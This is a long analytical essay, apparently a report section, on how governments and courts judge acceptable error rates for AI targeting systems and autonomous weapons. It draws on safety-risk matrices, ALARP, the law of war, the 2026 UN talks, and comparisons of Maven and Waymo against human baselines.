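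A separate rating for ethical risk determines who must approve a project. The organisation running the project approves minor and moderate risks, while major ones go to a defence-wide body such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A project whose safeguards are documented but mostly not carried out could therefore get a lower rating, and a more junior approver, than it should. The ministry has not published its detailed toolkit for assessing these risks, so outsiders cannot check how it would rate a given weapon.

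### The American matrix

The US military instead asks how senior an official must be to accept the risk that remains, using the method in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard on system safety. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, but in October 2024 it had not decided whether to recommend a new edition.

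Engineers first rate each hazard's severity as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. They then rate its probability from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a further level for hazards they have eliminated. A matrix turns each combination of severity and probability into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

A separate Pentagon instruction determines who may accept each level of risk. A 2012 briefing published by the NDIA, a defence industry association, gives the ranks. For a hazard that could kill, they work out as follows:

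| Probability of the event | Risk level | Official who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Head of acquisition for the armed service |
| Remote | Serious | Executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | Manager of the individual programme |

The US Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007) made an assistant secretary responsible for accepting high risks. The US Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) still provides for tracking the risks accepted at the top two levels. The ranks of those who accept risks may have changed since, because the Pentagon amended the underlying instruction in April 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

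This system records who accepted each risk. Officials must accept a risk before exposing anyone to it, and a representative of the weapon's users must agree in writing to any serious or high risk. But the Pentagon defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Programmes must reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, but they don't have to show that a rejected safeguard was grossly too expensive, as a British mine owner had to do to justify leaving a roof unsupported.

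The matrix also groups severity crudely, putting an error that could kill one person in the same column as one that could kill a thousand or destroy $10 million of equipment. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but the standard's main text does not specify one in a million of what. Carl Walske worried about the same omission for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Programmes must at least document the numerical definitions they use.

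The Pentagon concedes that probability does not work well for software, because the failure rate of a software function is "difficult at best" to determine and engineers cannot estimate it from historical data as they do for hardware. They therefore classify software by how much control it has. The top category, autonomous software, controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent an accident. Below it are software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, software whose commands someone or something else must complete, and software that only supplies information for decisions. Software in the lowest category has no effect on safety.

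The more control the software has, and the worse the harm it could cause, the more checking the engineers must do. If autonomous software could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If the software only influences an operator's decisions, they can skip the analysis of design and code, even if the worst outcome is a death. A programme can leave out some of the required checks, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk at a correspondingly high level and have an official accept that risk.

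Much therefore depends on how the Pentagon classifies a decision aid. A lower category, for software that merely influences decisions, is meant for cases where the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident. An analyst who receives a false flag does have to act, by rejecting it. A developer could still argue for the lower category because a person makes the final decision, but the developer would be assuming that the person will catch the error. Boeing similarly assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond correctly when the flight-control software malfunctioned.

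The standard's ranking of safeguards is a good argument against this assumption. The ranking runs from removing the hazard through design, which is most effective, down to procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone for hazards that could kill. Telling analysts to check every flag carefully is a procedure, so it should not be the only safeguard against a false flag leading to a strike.

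### Do civilians in the target country count?

ALARP can protect people only if officials include them in the calculation. In civilian life, HSE expects employers to consider the risk to the public as well as to their own staff, including any local community that an accident would affect, such as a town next to a chemical works. It is much less clear that this duty covers a foreign town beneath a British drone. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 1 Defence Safety Management System Framework* (2023) describes its purpose as delivering the duty of care "towards personnel".

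The ministry's AI directive takes more people into account. Project teams must identify everyone the system affects, explicitly including civilians and even the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. But they have to show only that the positive effects outweigh the negative ones, whereas Asquith's test is weighted in favour of safety. A safeguard that costs twice the value of the civilian lives it saves would be required under his test of gross disproportion, but might not be under the directive.

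In 2023 the Pentagon added civilian harm to its safety standard, following a 2022 plan to reduce such harm. The plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the amendment defines civilian harm and directs programmes to identify any requirements for reducing it, but lists no change to the severity categories or the matrix. The categories refer to "death", so they cover a foreign civilian's death as well as an American's. But civilians, unlike the weapon's users, have no representative who must agree to serious risks.

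One reply is that nothing in the logic of ALARP depends on nationality. A government could decide tomorrow to count every civilian equally, and to use one value of life everywhere so that people in poor countries did not come out cheaper. This answers the problem of who is in the calculation, but not the problem of why the remaining risk is tolerable. HSE's middle band is for risks that people accept in return for benefits such as jobs and electricity. A family living near an enemy barracks may get nothing from the weapon except the risk. (Some civilians do benefit, such as those in a town the weapon defends.)

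For civilians who gain nothing, ALARP still supports a duty to fit every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, but it does not justify telling them that the remaining risk is tolerable because it is below 1 in 10,000. The law of war instead protects them through a duty to take feasible precautions.

### What is "cost" when delay also costs lives?

Asquith's list of sacrifices included time, which in a coal mine mostly meant money. In a war, missiles may get through during the six months spent improving a missile-defence system. Critics of ALARP could fairly object that it treats caution as a financial cost to a ministry, when soldiers may die because of the delay.

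The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* has a rule for a similar case. If a safeguard moves risk onto other people, the added risk should be subtracted from the safeguard's benefit. Its example is a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of in bulk, which protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums.

The subtraction can reverse the decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent three expected civilian deaths, but the delay in fitting it would lead to four soldiers' deaths. If officials treated the soldiers' deaths as an ordinary cost, that cost would be only 1.3 times the benefit, which is far from grossly disproportionate. ALARP would therefore require the safeguard, and one more person would die than without it. If officials subtract the soldiers' deaths first, the safeguard has no net benefit and they should reject it. Gross disproportion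 is therefore the wrong test for weighing some lives against others, though it makes sense for weighing money against lives.

This assumes that a soldier's death and a civilian's count the same. Some people would give the civilian more weight, because soldiers accept danger as part of their job. HSE's ceiling lets workers bear ten times as much risk as the public. Officials should openly state whatever weights they use, not hide them in the disproportion factor.

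The objection about delay is therefore correct, but it is easy to abuse. The people who want to field a weapon usually estimate how many lives it will save, and an optimistic estimate could justify omitting almost any safeguard. If the owner has to show gross disproportion, the owner should also have to support any claim about lives lost to delay with evidence as good as that demanded for the safeguard. A weapon can also usually be fielded in some places before others. A navy could use a system over open sea while engineers were still working on the version for coastal cities.

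Governments may also argue that war is an emergency. HSE accepts that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war", and that emergency services may take normally intolerable risks for a short time to save lives. But wars can last for years, far longer than the fires for which a fire crew is allowed such risks. HSE also expects a dangerous machine to have a guard even if it is used only briefly. The emergency argument might justify using an unfinished system to stop an imminent missile attack, but it weakens with every month in which the ministry could have finished the work.

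### Can anyone judge disproportion when the probability is unknown?

In the £4 million example, officials knew the safeguard would prevent half a death. For a learned system facing an enemy who adapts, they may not know even roughly how many deaths a safeguard would prevent. Suppose the system will carry out 1,000 engagements, each failure kills one person, and the safeguard halves the failure rate. If the rate without it is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents half a death and costs four times its benefit. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, it prevents 0.005 of a death, worth £10,000, and costs 400 times its benefit. An official who cannot tell these two cases apart cannot calculate whether the risk is ALARP.

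Sometimes the official does not need to know the exact failure rate and can instead work out what rate would make the safeguard worth requiring. With a disproportion factor of ten, the £4 million must be spent if the safeguard prevents at least a fifth of a death, which means a failure rate of about 1 in 2,500 or worse. Testers then have to find out only whether the system fails more or less often than that, which is still hard but much easier than measuring the rate exactly.

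HSE usually avoids the calculation. It expects employers to adopt established good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk. Where the uncertainty is too great for normal risk assessment, it builds credible scenarios, up to the worst possible case, and asks for stricter controls as uncertainty grows. It also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, so under this approach an untested targeting system would not be considered safe just because it had never killed the wrong person.

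Following good practice works well for a machine guard, because engineers have been fitting guards for generations. New hazards are harder, and HSE acknowledges that there may be no good practice for them. The British ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. But some good practice carries over from older weapons, such as timers and geographic boundaries, which are probably cheap compared with the weapon.

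The burden of proof could settle the remaining cases. If the owner must prove gross disproportion and cannot, because nobody knows the probability, the owner must fit the safeguard. This rule would oblige a ministry to buy every safeguard anyone could imagine if it had no limit, so HSE confines the duty to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Mistaking a tractor for a tank is foreseeable, and so is an enemy's use of decoys.

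Some systems will have an unknown failure rate and no affordable safeguard that helps much. ALARP does not justify approving them merely because nothing more is reasonably practicable. In its top band of risk, HSE considers banning an activity when no control measure exists that "one could feel confident would work in practice". JSP 936 sets a similar limit for AI. If problems such as unpredictable behaviour make it too risky to rely on the evidence for a system, the ministry's rule is that "AI must not be adopted".

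## What the law of war requires of a fallible weapon

The law of war sets no general limit on how often a weapon may fail. The limits in the mines treaty are rare exceptions, and they do not apply to the choice of targets. Otherwise, the law regulates the conduct of people who use weapons that they know will sometimes go wrong.

### Rules in place of a number

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires.

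The law of war sets no level of accuracy below which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. In 2007 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on rockets that Croatian Serb forces had fired at Zagreb in 1995. At the range they were fired from, the rockets could land about a kilometre off target, and each one scattered hundreds of small bombs. The judges held that the weapon was incapable of hitting specific targets, and that firing it at a city was therefore indiscriminate. Firing the same rockets at an army camped on an empty plain might have been lawful. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on where and how people use the weapon, so a reviewer needs to know this operational profile as much as the weapon's accuracy.

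Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which allows an attack that is expected to kill civilians incidentally unless the loss would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and two honest officers could disagree about whether destroying a rocket launcher justifies two civilian deaths.

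Under Article 57's rules on precautions, attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. The mines treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. This standard resembles ALARP, but an attacker does not have to show that the burden of a rejected precaution was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

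The duty to verify matters most for error rates. In the earlier example, a drone's software raised 590 flags, of which only 95 were real targets. An officer who ordered strikes on all 590 when the drone could have circled for a second look would not have done everything feasible to verify the targets. If missiles were seconds from hitting a ship, the same software might be the best check available. With an autonomous weapon, no person looks at the particular target, so the operator has to do much of the verifying beforehand by restricting where the weapon may search, for how long, and for what.

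### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either, so the treaty bound neither the United States nor Iran in their 2026 war.

Most of the same rules still bind these states as customary law, which develops when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts that it must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive incidental harm and take feasible precautions, but it has disputed some details. The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, whereas the Pentagon denied in its law of war manual that any such legal presumption existed. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must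 now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. Neither version of the manual specifies how much doubt rules out an attack.

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct a legal review to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy, not because of the treaty. Ukraine's delegate said at UN talks in September 2026 that some states outside the treaty have effective review procedures and some members have none, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result.

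### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, not by how it turned out. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general, devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the situation, as it appeared to him at the time, could have justified the destruction. The Yugoslavia tribunal later judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

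For a machine-learning system, the information available to a commander includes its test results. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, reportedly recognised tanks only half as often in snow as in good weather. A commander who had seen both results could not reasonably rely on the good-weather figure during a snowstorm. If the commander had seen only the good-weather figure, they might be blameless, and the fault would lie with whoever left out the snow result.

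This standard excuses reasonable mistakes and sets no limit on their number, so in principle an army could make a thousand mistaken strikes, all of them lawful. But by the tenth mistaken strike the commander should know about the first nine, which makes the tenth harder to excuse. The commander will know about them only if someone investigates each strike and reports back before the next one.

### The Gotovina case

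Judges have tried to turn this standard into a number at least once. In August 1995 Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, led an offensive to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces, and his artillery shelled Knin and three other towns. The Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide whether his gunners had aimed at military targets and sometimes missed, or had targeted whole towns. Unguided shells scatter, so a crater in a residential street was consistent with either.

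The trial judges accepted that gunners might have been aiming at a lawful target if their shell landed within 200 metres of it. They treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an attack on the town itself. They also relied on other evidence, including Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire. In April 2011 they convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years in prison. Critics of the judgment calculated that about 95% of the shells had landed within 200 metres of a lawful target.

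In November 2012 the appeals chamber acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre margin. The trial judges had no evidence for that figure and did not explain where it came from. They had heard that wind, air temperature and the speed of a shell all affect where it lands, but they applied one margin to every impact, whatever the range. The majority did not propose a better margin. They thought that without one nobody could say which shells had missed by too much, and that the gunners might have aimed some of them at moving military vehicles. The two dissenters thought that the remaining evidence could still support a conviction.

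A judge asked to set an acceptable error rate for an AI targeting system, say 2%, would likewise need evidence of how that system performed in the conditions where the army used it. A rate taken from another weapon, or from a test in clear weather, would be as hard to defend on appeal as the 200-metre limit.

Exceeding the number would not be a crime in itself, either. The distances in the Gotovina case mattered as evidence of what the gunners meant to hit, and error rates could serve the same purpose. Suppose realistic tests showed that a weapon engages the wrong object 1 time in 100, and investigators find 5 wrong engagements in 100. If errors are independent, chance would produce five or more in only about one of every 300 sets of 100 engagements, so a judge could reasonably suspect that the army had used the weapon outside the tested conditions. The suspicion should be weaker than that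 figure suggests, because identical software tends to repeat its errors. The judge would also still have to find out what the commander knew.

The Gotovina ruling also gives armies an incentive not to measure their systems' error rates, because prosecutors must prove their case and would have less evidence without those measurements. Record-keeping is a partial remedy. If an autonomous weapon logs which object it selected and how it classified that object, investigators do not have to infer the intended target from a crater.

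### The numbers that armed forces set for themselves

Armed forces have their own rules about certainty. US troops invading Iraq in 2003 carried cards requiring them to identify a target positively before firing, defined as "reasonable certainty" that it was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for strikes on terrorism suspects outside active war zones, both that the suspect was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. Neither standard is defined as a percentage. If reasonable certainty meant 95%, and US forces had been 95% sure of each of the 13,000 targets they struck in the Iran war, about 650 of the strikes would have complied with the rule but hit something that was not a legitimate military target.

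Militaries have set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003 the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. In December 2024 the newspaper reported that an Israeli order, issued on the day of the October 2023 Hamas attack, had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

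These thresholds determine who must approve a strike, much as the Pentagon's risk matrix determines who must accept a hazard. They are not legal limits. The law weighs expected civilian deaths against the target's importance, so a strike expected to kill three civilians can be unlawful and one expected to kill 40 could be lawful.

Estimates of civilian deaths also leave out errors, because planners assume that the target is the right one and consider only who else is nearby. If an air force bombs an enemy headquarters and kills five people in the house next door, as planners expected, the deaths are incidental harm that someone accepted in advance. But if it bombs the wrong house, the deaths are an error, and there is no military advantage to weigh against them.

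An error of this kind can still be lawful. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant with a car bomb. The Air Force's inspector general blamed mistakes in execution, combined with the team's tendency to see what it expected, and found no violation of the law of war. The reasonable commander standard depends on this distinction between lawful and unlawful mistakes.

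A measured error rate makes the two kinds of harm harder to distinguish, because a commander can then expect errors. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong object once in every 100 engagements and kills three civilians each time it does. Each engagement then carries 0.03 expected civilian deaths from error, far below any threshold. Over 1,000 engagements, the expected total is 30 deaths, about as many as would have required Rumsfeld's approval for a single strike in 2003, but no senior official would have to approve them. The better reading of article 51 is that these deaths belong in the proportionality assessment, since the treaty covers incidental losses that an attack "may be expected to cause", and a commander with the test results does expect them. Armies could apply their thresholds to a whole mission or a whole batch of weapons, so that someone senior would make the decision.

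### Can an unpredictable system pass legal review?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, doubts that most autonomous weapons can comply with the law. Its argument depends on a distinction in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) between reliability, or how often a system fails, and predictability, or knowing what it will do in particular circumstances. A loitering weapon may find a radar and dive onto it every time, but the person who launched it still does not know which radar it will hit, when it will strike, or whether civilians live beside the target.

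That kind of unpredictability affects every autonomous weapon, because something in the environment triggers the attack. Machine learning adds another kind, because even the developers may not be able to explain how the system reaches its output. A commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects will find it hard to judge whether they are excessive. The ICRC therefore doubted that autonomous weapons could be lawful outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

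In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed rules based on these doubts. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, largely because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It would also allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target, but by the afternoon it may be carrying commuters again, and a weapon still searching for it might not detect the change.

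Others think the existing law is enough. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, because there are places, such as the open sea or a desert, with few or no civilians to mistake for targets. Russia told the committee preparing the November 2026 conference on conventional weapons that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that the weapons could reduce the harm the law exists to prevent, a version of the claim that machines could comply with the law better than soldiers.

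Schmitt and the ICRC disagree less than they appear to, since both would probably allow a ship's gun to engage missiles over open sea. They differ over who should bear the uncertainty in other settings. Article 36 helps here because it covers use in "some or all circumstances", so reviewers can approve a weapon for use at sea and refuse it for use in cities. They do not need to predict what a learned system will do with each object, provided that they have good evidence of how often it goes wrong in the approved setting and that its worst errors are limited. Without that evidence, the system should fail review, because the state cannot determine whether using it would be unlawful, as the treaty requires.

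A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said at the September talks that the law does not contain a separate requirement of predictability. The delegate argued that predictability is a practical necessity implied by the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality, since both assume that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack. This seems right, and it is a reply to states that object to predictability as a new obligation, but it does not establish how much predictability a reviewer should require.

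Reviewers may also struggle to decide what counts as the weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, with the roles changing as circumstances do. A new UN definition covers combinations that can do this without an operator's intervention. Sari argues that, read literally, the definition could make ordinary sensors subject to article 36 review because they might feed data to an autonomous weapon. Reviewers could test every sensor and still not have tested the combination that kills someone. Similarly, a system that has learned from new images since its review may have a different error rate, so commanders can infer little from the old approval.

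### What states agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the mines treaty. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement. The group decided by consensus, which in practice gave every member a veto.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an early draft, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under it, states should test their weapons, including through realistic simulations of use, to understand their capabilities and limits. By the summer of 2026 the draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, but it did not define "adequately" or give a failure rate.

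When the experts met for the last time, in early September, they disagreed even about the qualifier. Australia wanted "adequately" and Britain preferred "sufficiently". Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text would require. Ukraine, which was at war, thought the requirement was "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants a weapon to be reliable.

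States had a similar argument about testing. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted simulations to be realistic, while Britain thought simulations would not be necessary in every case. The Utrecht delegate worried that the latest draft, by dropping the word "variable" before "environments", could let a state test a weapon in a few settings unlike those where it would use it. The delegate also suggested that states keep operational logs, and listed other paragraphs that would preserve much of the meaning of predictability and reliability if the disputed words were removed.

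US and Russian diplomats removed the requirements that systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner during about 15 hours of closed talks, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They also reportedly removed a provision requiring people to verify targets identified by AI before striking them. The group adopted its report on 4 September. Its chair later said that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". A state could meet that requirement by understanding that its weapon often hits the wrong object, although using the weapon might then break other rules.

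The text kept legal reviews, but states interpreted even this differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the adoption that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that the word "must" in the text created no new ones. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

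At the CCW's review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account on a site published by the advocacy group Lex International. On 21 November the states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Because consensus is required, either the United States or Russia could block any attempt to restore the words "predictable" and "reliable".

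## Requiring the machine to do at least as well as a person

When Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, it was comparing the weapons with soldiers, who also make mistakes. A government that adopts this comparison as its standard must find out how often soldiers make mistakes, because their error rate becomes the limit for the machine and the government does not have to choose a tolerable number of deaths itself.

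### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Armed forces already have people choose targets.
2. Those people choose wrongly at some rate, *h*, which is the human baseline.
3. A machine that does the same job and is wrong less often than *h* would kill fewer people by mistake.
4. Armed forces may therefore use it.

The best-known advocate of this standard is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines that behave better than soldiers, even if imperfect, could reduce civilian deaths and damage to property. IEEE Spectrum gives some of the reasons. A robot can take risks to protect civilians, for example by waiting for a clearer look when a soldier who waited might be shot. It has no anger or frustration to cloud its judgement, and it can combine information from more sources before firing. A robot working beside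 soldiers could also report their violations.

Some evidence supports the claim about emotions. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) describes findings by the US Army's medical command that troops who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. But misidentifying a target is a different failure from mistreating civilians, and a robot that never gets angry can still mistake a civilian for a fighter or a tractor for a tank. Arkin's example is a robot pilot that holds fire on a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, and later destroys another tank in a remote place. This assumes that the robot correctly recognises the tank, the cemetery and the civilians, which is the part most in doubt.

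Arkin makes the argument conditional. He has written that he is "not averse to a ban" if the machines cannot reduce civilian casualties.

French transport law has used a similar standard for more than twenty years. French engineers call it GAME, short for "globally at least equivalent". *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from STRMTG, the state agency responsible for the safety of metros and trams, explains how builders can show that a new line meets it. The line's overall safety for passengers, staff and third parties must at least match the existing level. *Décret n° 2017-439* (2017) sets a similar rule for some railways. France has since extended the principle to automated road vehicles, and STRMTG issued a guide for them in November 2025.

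The French rule compares one whole transport system, including its staff, with another. Its baseline comes from the accident records that existing railways keep, and armies have much less data for setting one.

### How often are people wrong?

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 150 Americans who died in action, almost a quarter. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, so it doesn't measure *h*. If they had killed ten times as many, the share would have been about 3%, even with the same mistakes. Calculating *h* would require the number of occasions on which troops could have fired on their own side, which armies generally don't count.

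Figures for civilian casualties have the same problem, and they also depend on who investigates. In December 2021 the New York Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in the Middle East. The military's records put misidentification at only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The reporters did not visit every site, so the two samples differ. But an army that believed its own 4% figure would think its people rarely misidentified targets, and might reject a machine that was better at identifying them.

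### Maven against the analysts

The best-known direct comparison comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so Maven did not meet the human-baseline standard. Nordot gives the same figures for tanks.

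Snow makes tanks harder for people to see too, so Maven's 30% in snow should be compared with the analysts' score in snow, not with 84%. The figures also seem to describe how many of the tanks each side found, and an analyst who called every vehicle a tank would score 100% on that measure.

Maven's accuracy has varied widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. But more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Both could be true, since software can classify most objects correctly even if most of its detections are false. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green instead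 of desert. In Ukraine it fell to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the suppliers retrained the algorithms on new images.

These figures are now out of date. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* to have improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figure and does not describe the people it compared them with. The claim may well be true, given how fast image recognition has improved, but without those details an official could not use it to decide whether to approve a weapon. Recognition by a computer on board a drone is harder. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the drones she had investigated.

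Manson also reports that Maven's developers had no human baseline and found it hard to say whether their algorithms were better or worse than people. They argued that the comparison was unfair because software could search areas far too large for any team of analysts. This is a reasonable point. Suppose a region contains 1,000 tanks, and the analysts have time to study a tenth of the images. If they spot 84% of the tanks in those images, they find 84. Software that spots only 60%, but searches every image, finds 600. However, it also examines ten times as many tractors, any of which it could mistake for a tank.

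A machine that detects more than people do may not make fewer mistakes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven's detection led to an attack on civilians, yet a test that counted only detected vehicles would have scored it as a success.

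### Driverless cars

The standard suits road traffic much better, because people crash often, the police record many of the crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive in total.

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its figures imply three such crashes, against an expected 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap in serious crashes, even though three is a small number. If Waymo's cars would normally have had nine over that distance, they would still be 84% below the benchmark.

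The 58 crashes are an estimate. Waymo's researchers started with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes varies widely by location, with 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

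They then raised the injury benchmark, because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They made no such correction for serious injuries, so the 95% figure may slightly understate Waymo's advantage. The researchers also counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the mileage of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. Waymo's choices seem sound, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. Still, omitting the correction and counting crashes instead of vehicles would together shrink the reduction in injury crashes to about 53%.

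Waymo's benchmark covers everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

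Nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Waymo cannot calculate a rate for sober drivers for the same reason. When it assesses how well its cars avoid collisions, it uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it cannot turn that model into a crash rate. For serious crashes, the gap between Waymo and the average driver may be wide enough that this doesn't matter. If careful drivers crashed at only a quarter of the average rate, they would still have had about 15 serious crashes, five times as many as Waymo.

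Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before it releases each version, and does not treat these results as proof that they are. It bases the judgement on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The crash figures come later and show whether the judgement was right. To collect as much evidence as 271 million miles of driving provides, an army would have to use a weapon in several wars before learning whether it should have approved it. It could instead test people and machines on the same targets in realistic exercises, which takes many trials if the difference between them is small.

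### Which person?

A developer can make a machine look good by comparing it with people who work in poor conditions. Manson describes five people staring at drone footage all day and missing much of what it showed. Suppose tired analysts misidentify 4 objects in 100, rested analysts 1, and the software 2. Replacing tired analysts with software would halve the errors, but hiring more analysts and shortening their shifts would cut them by three quarters.

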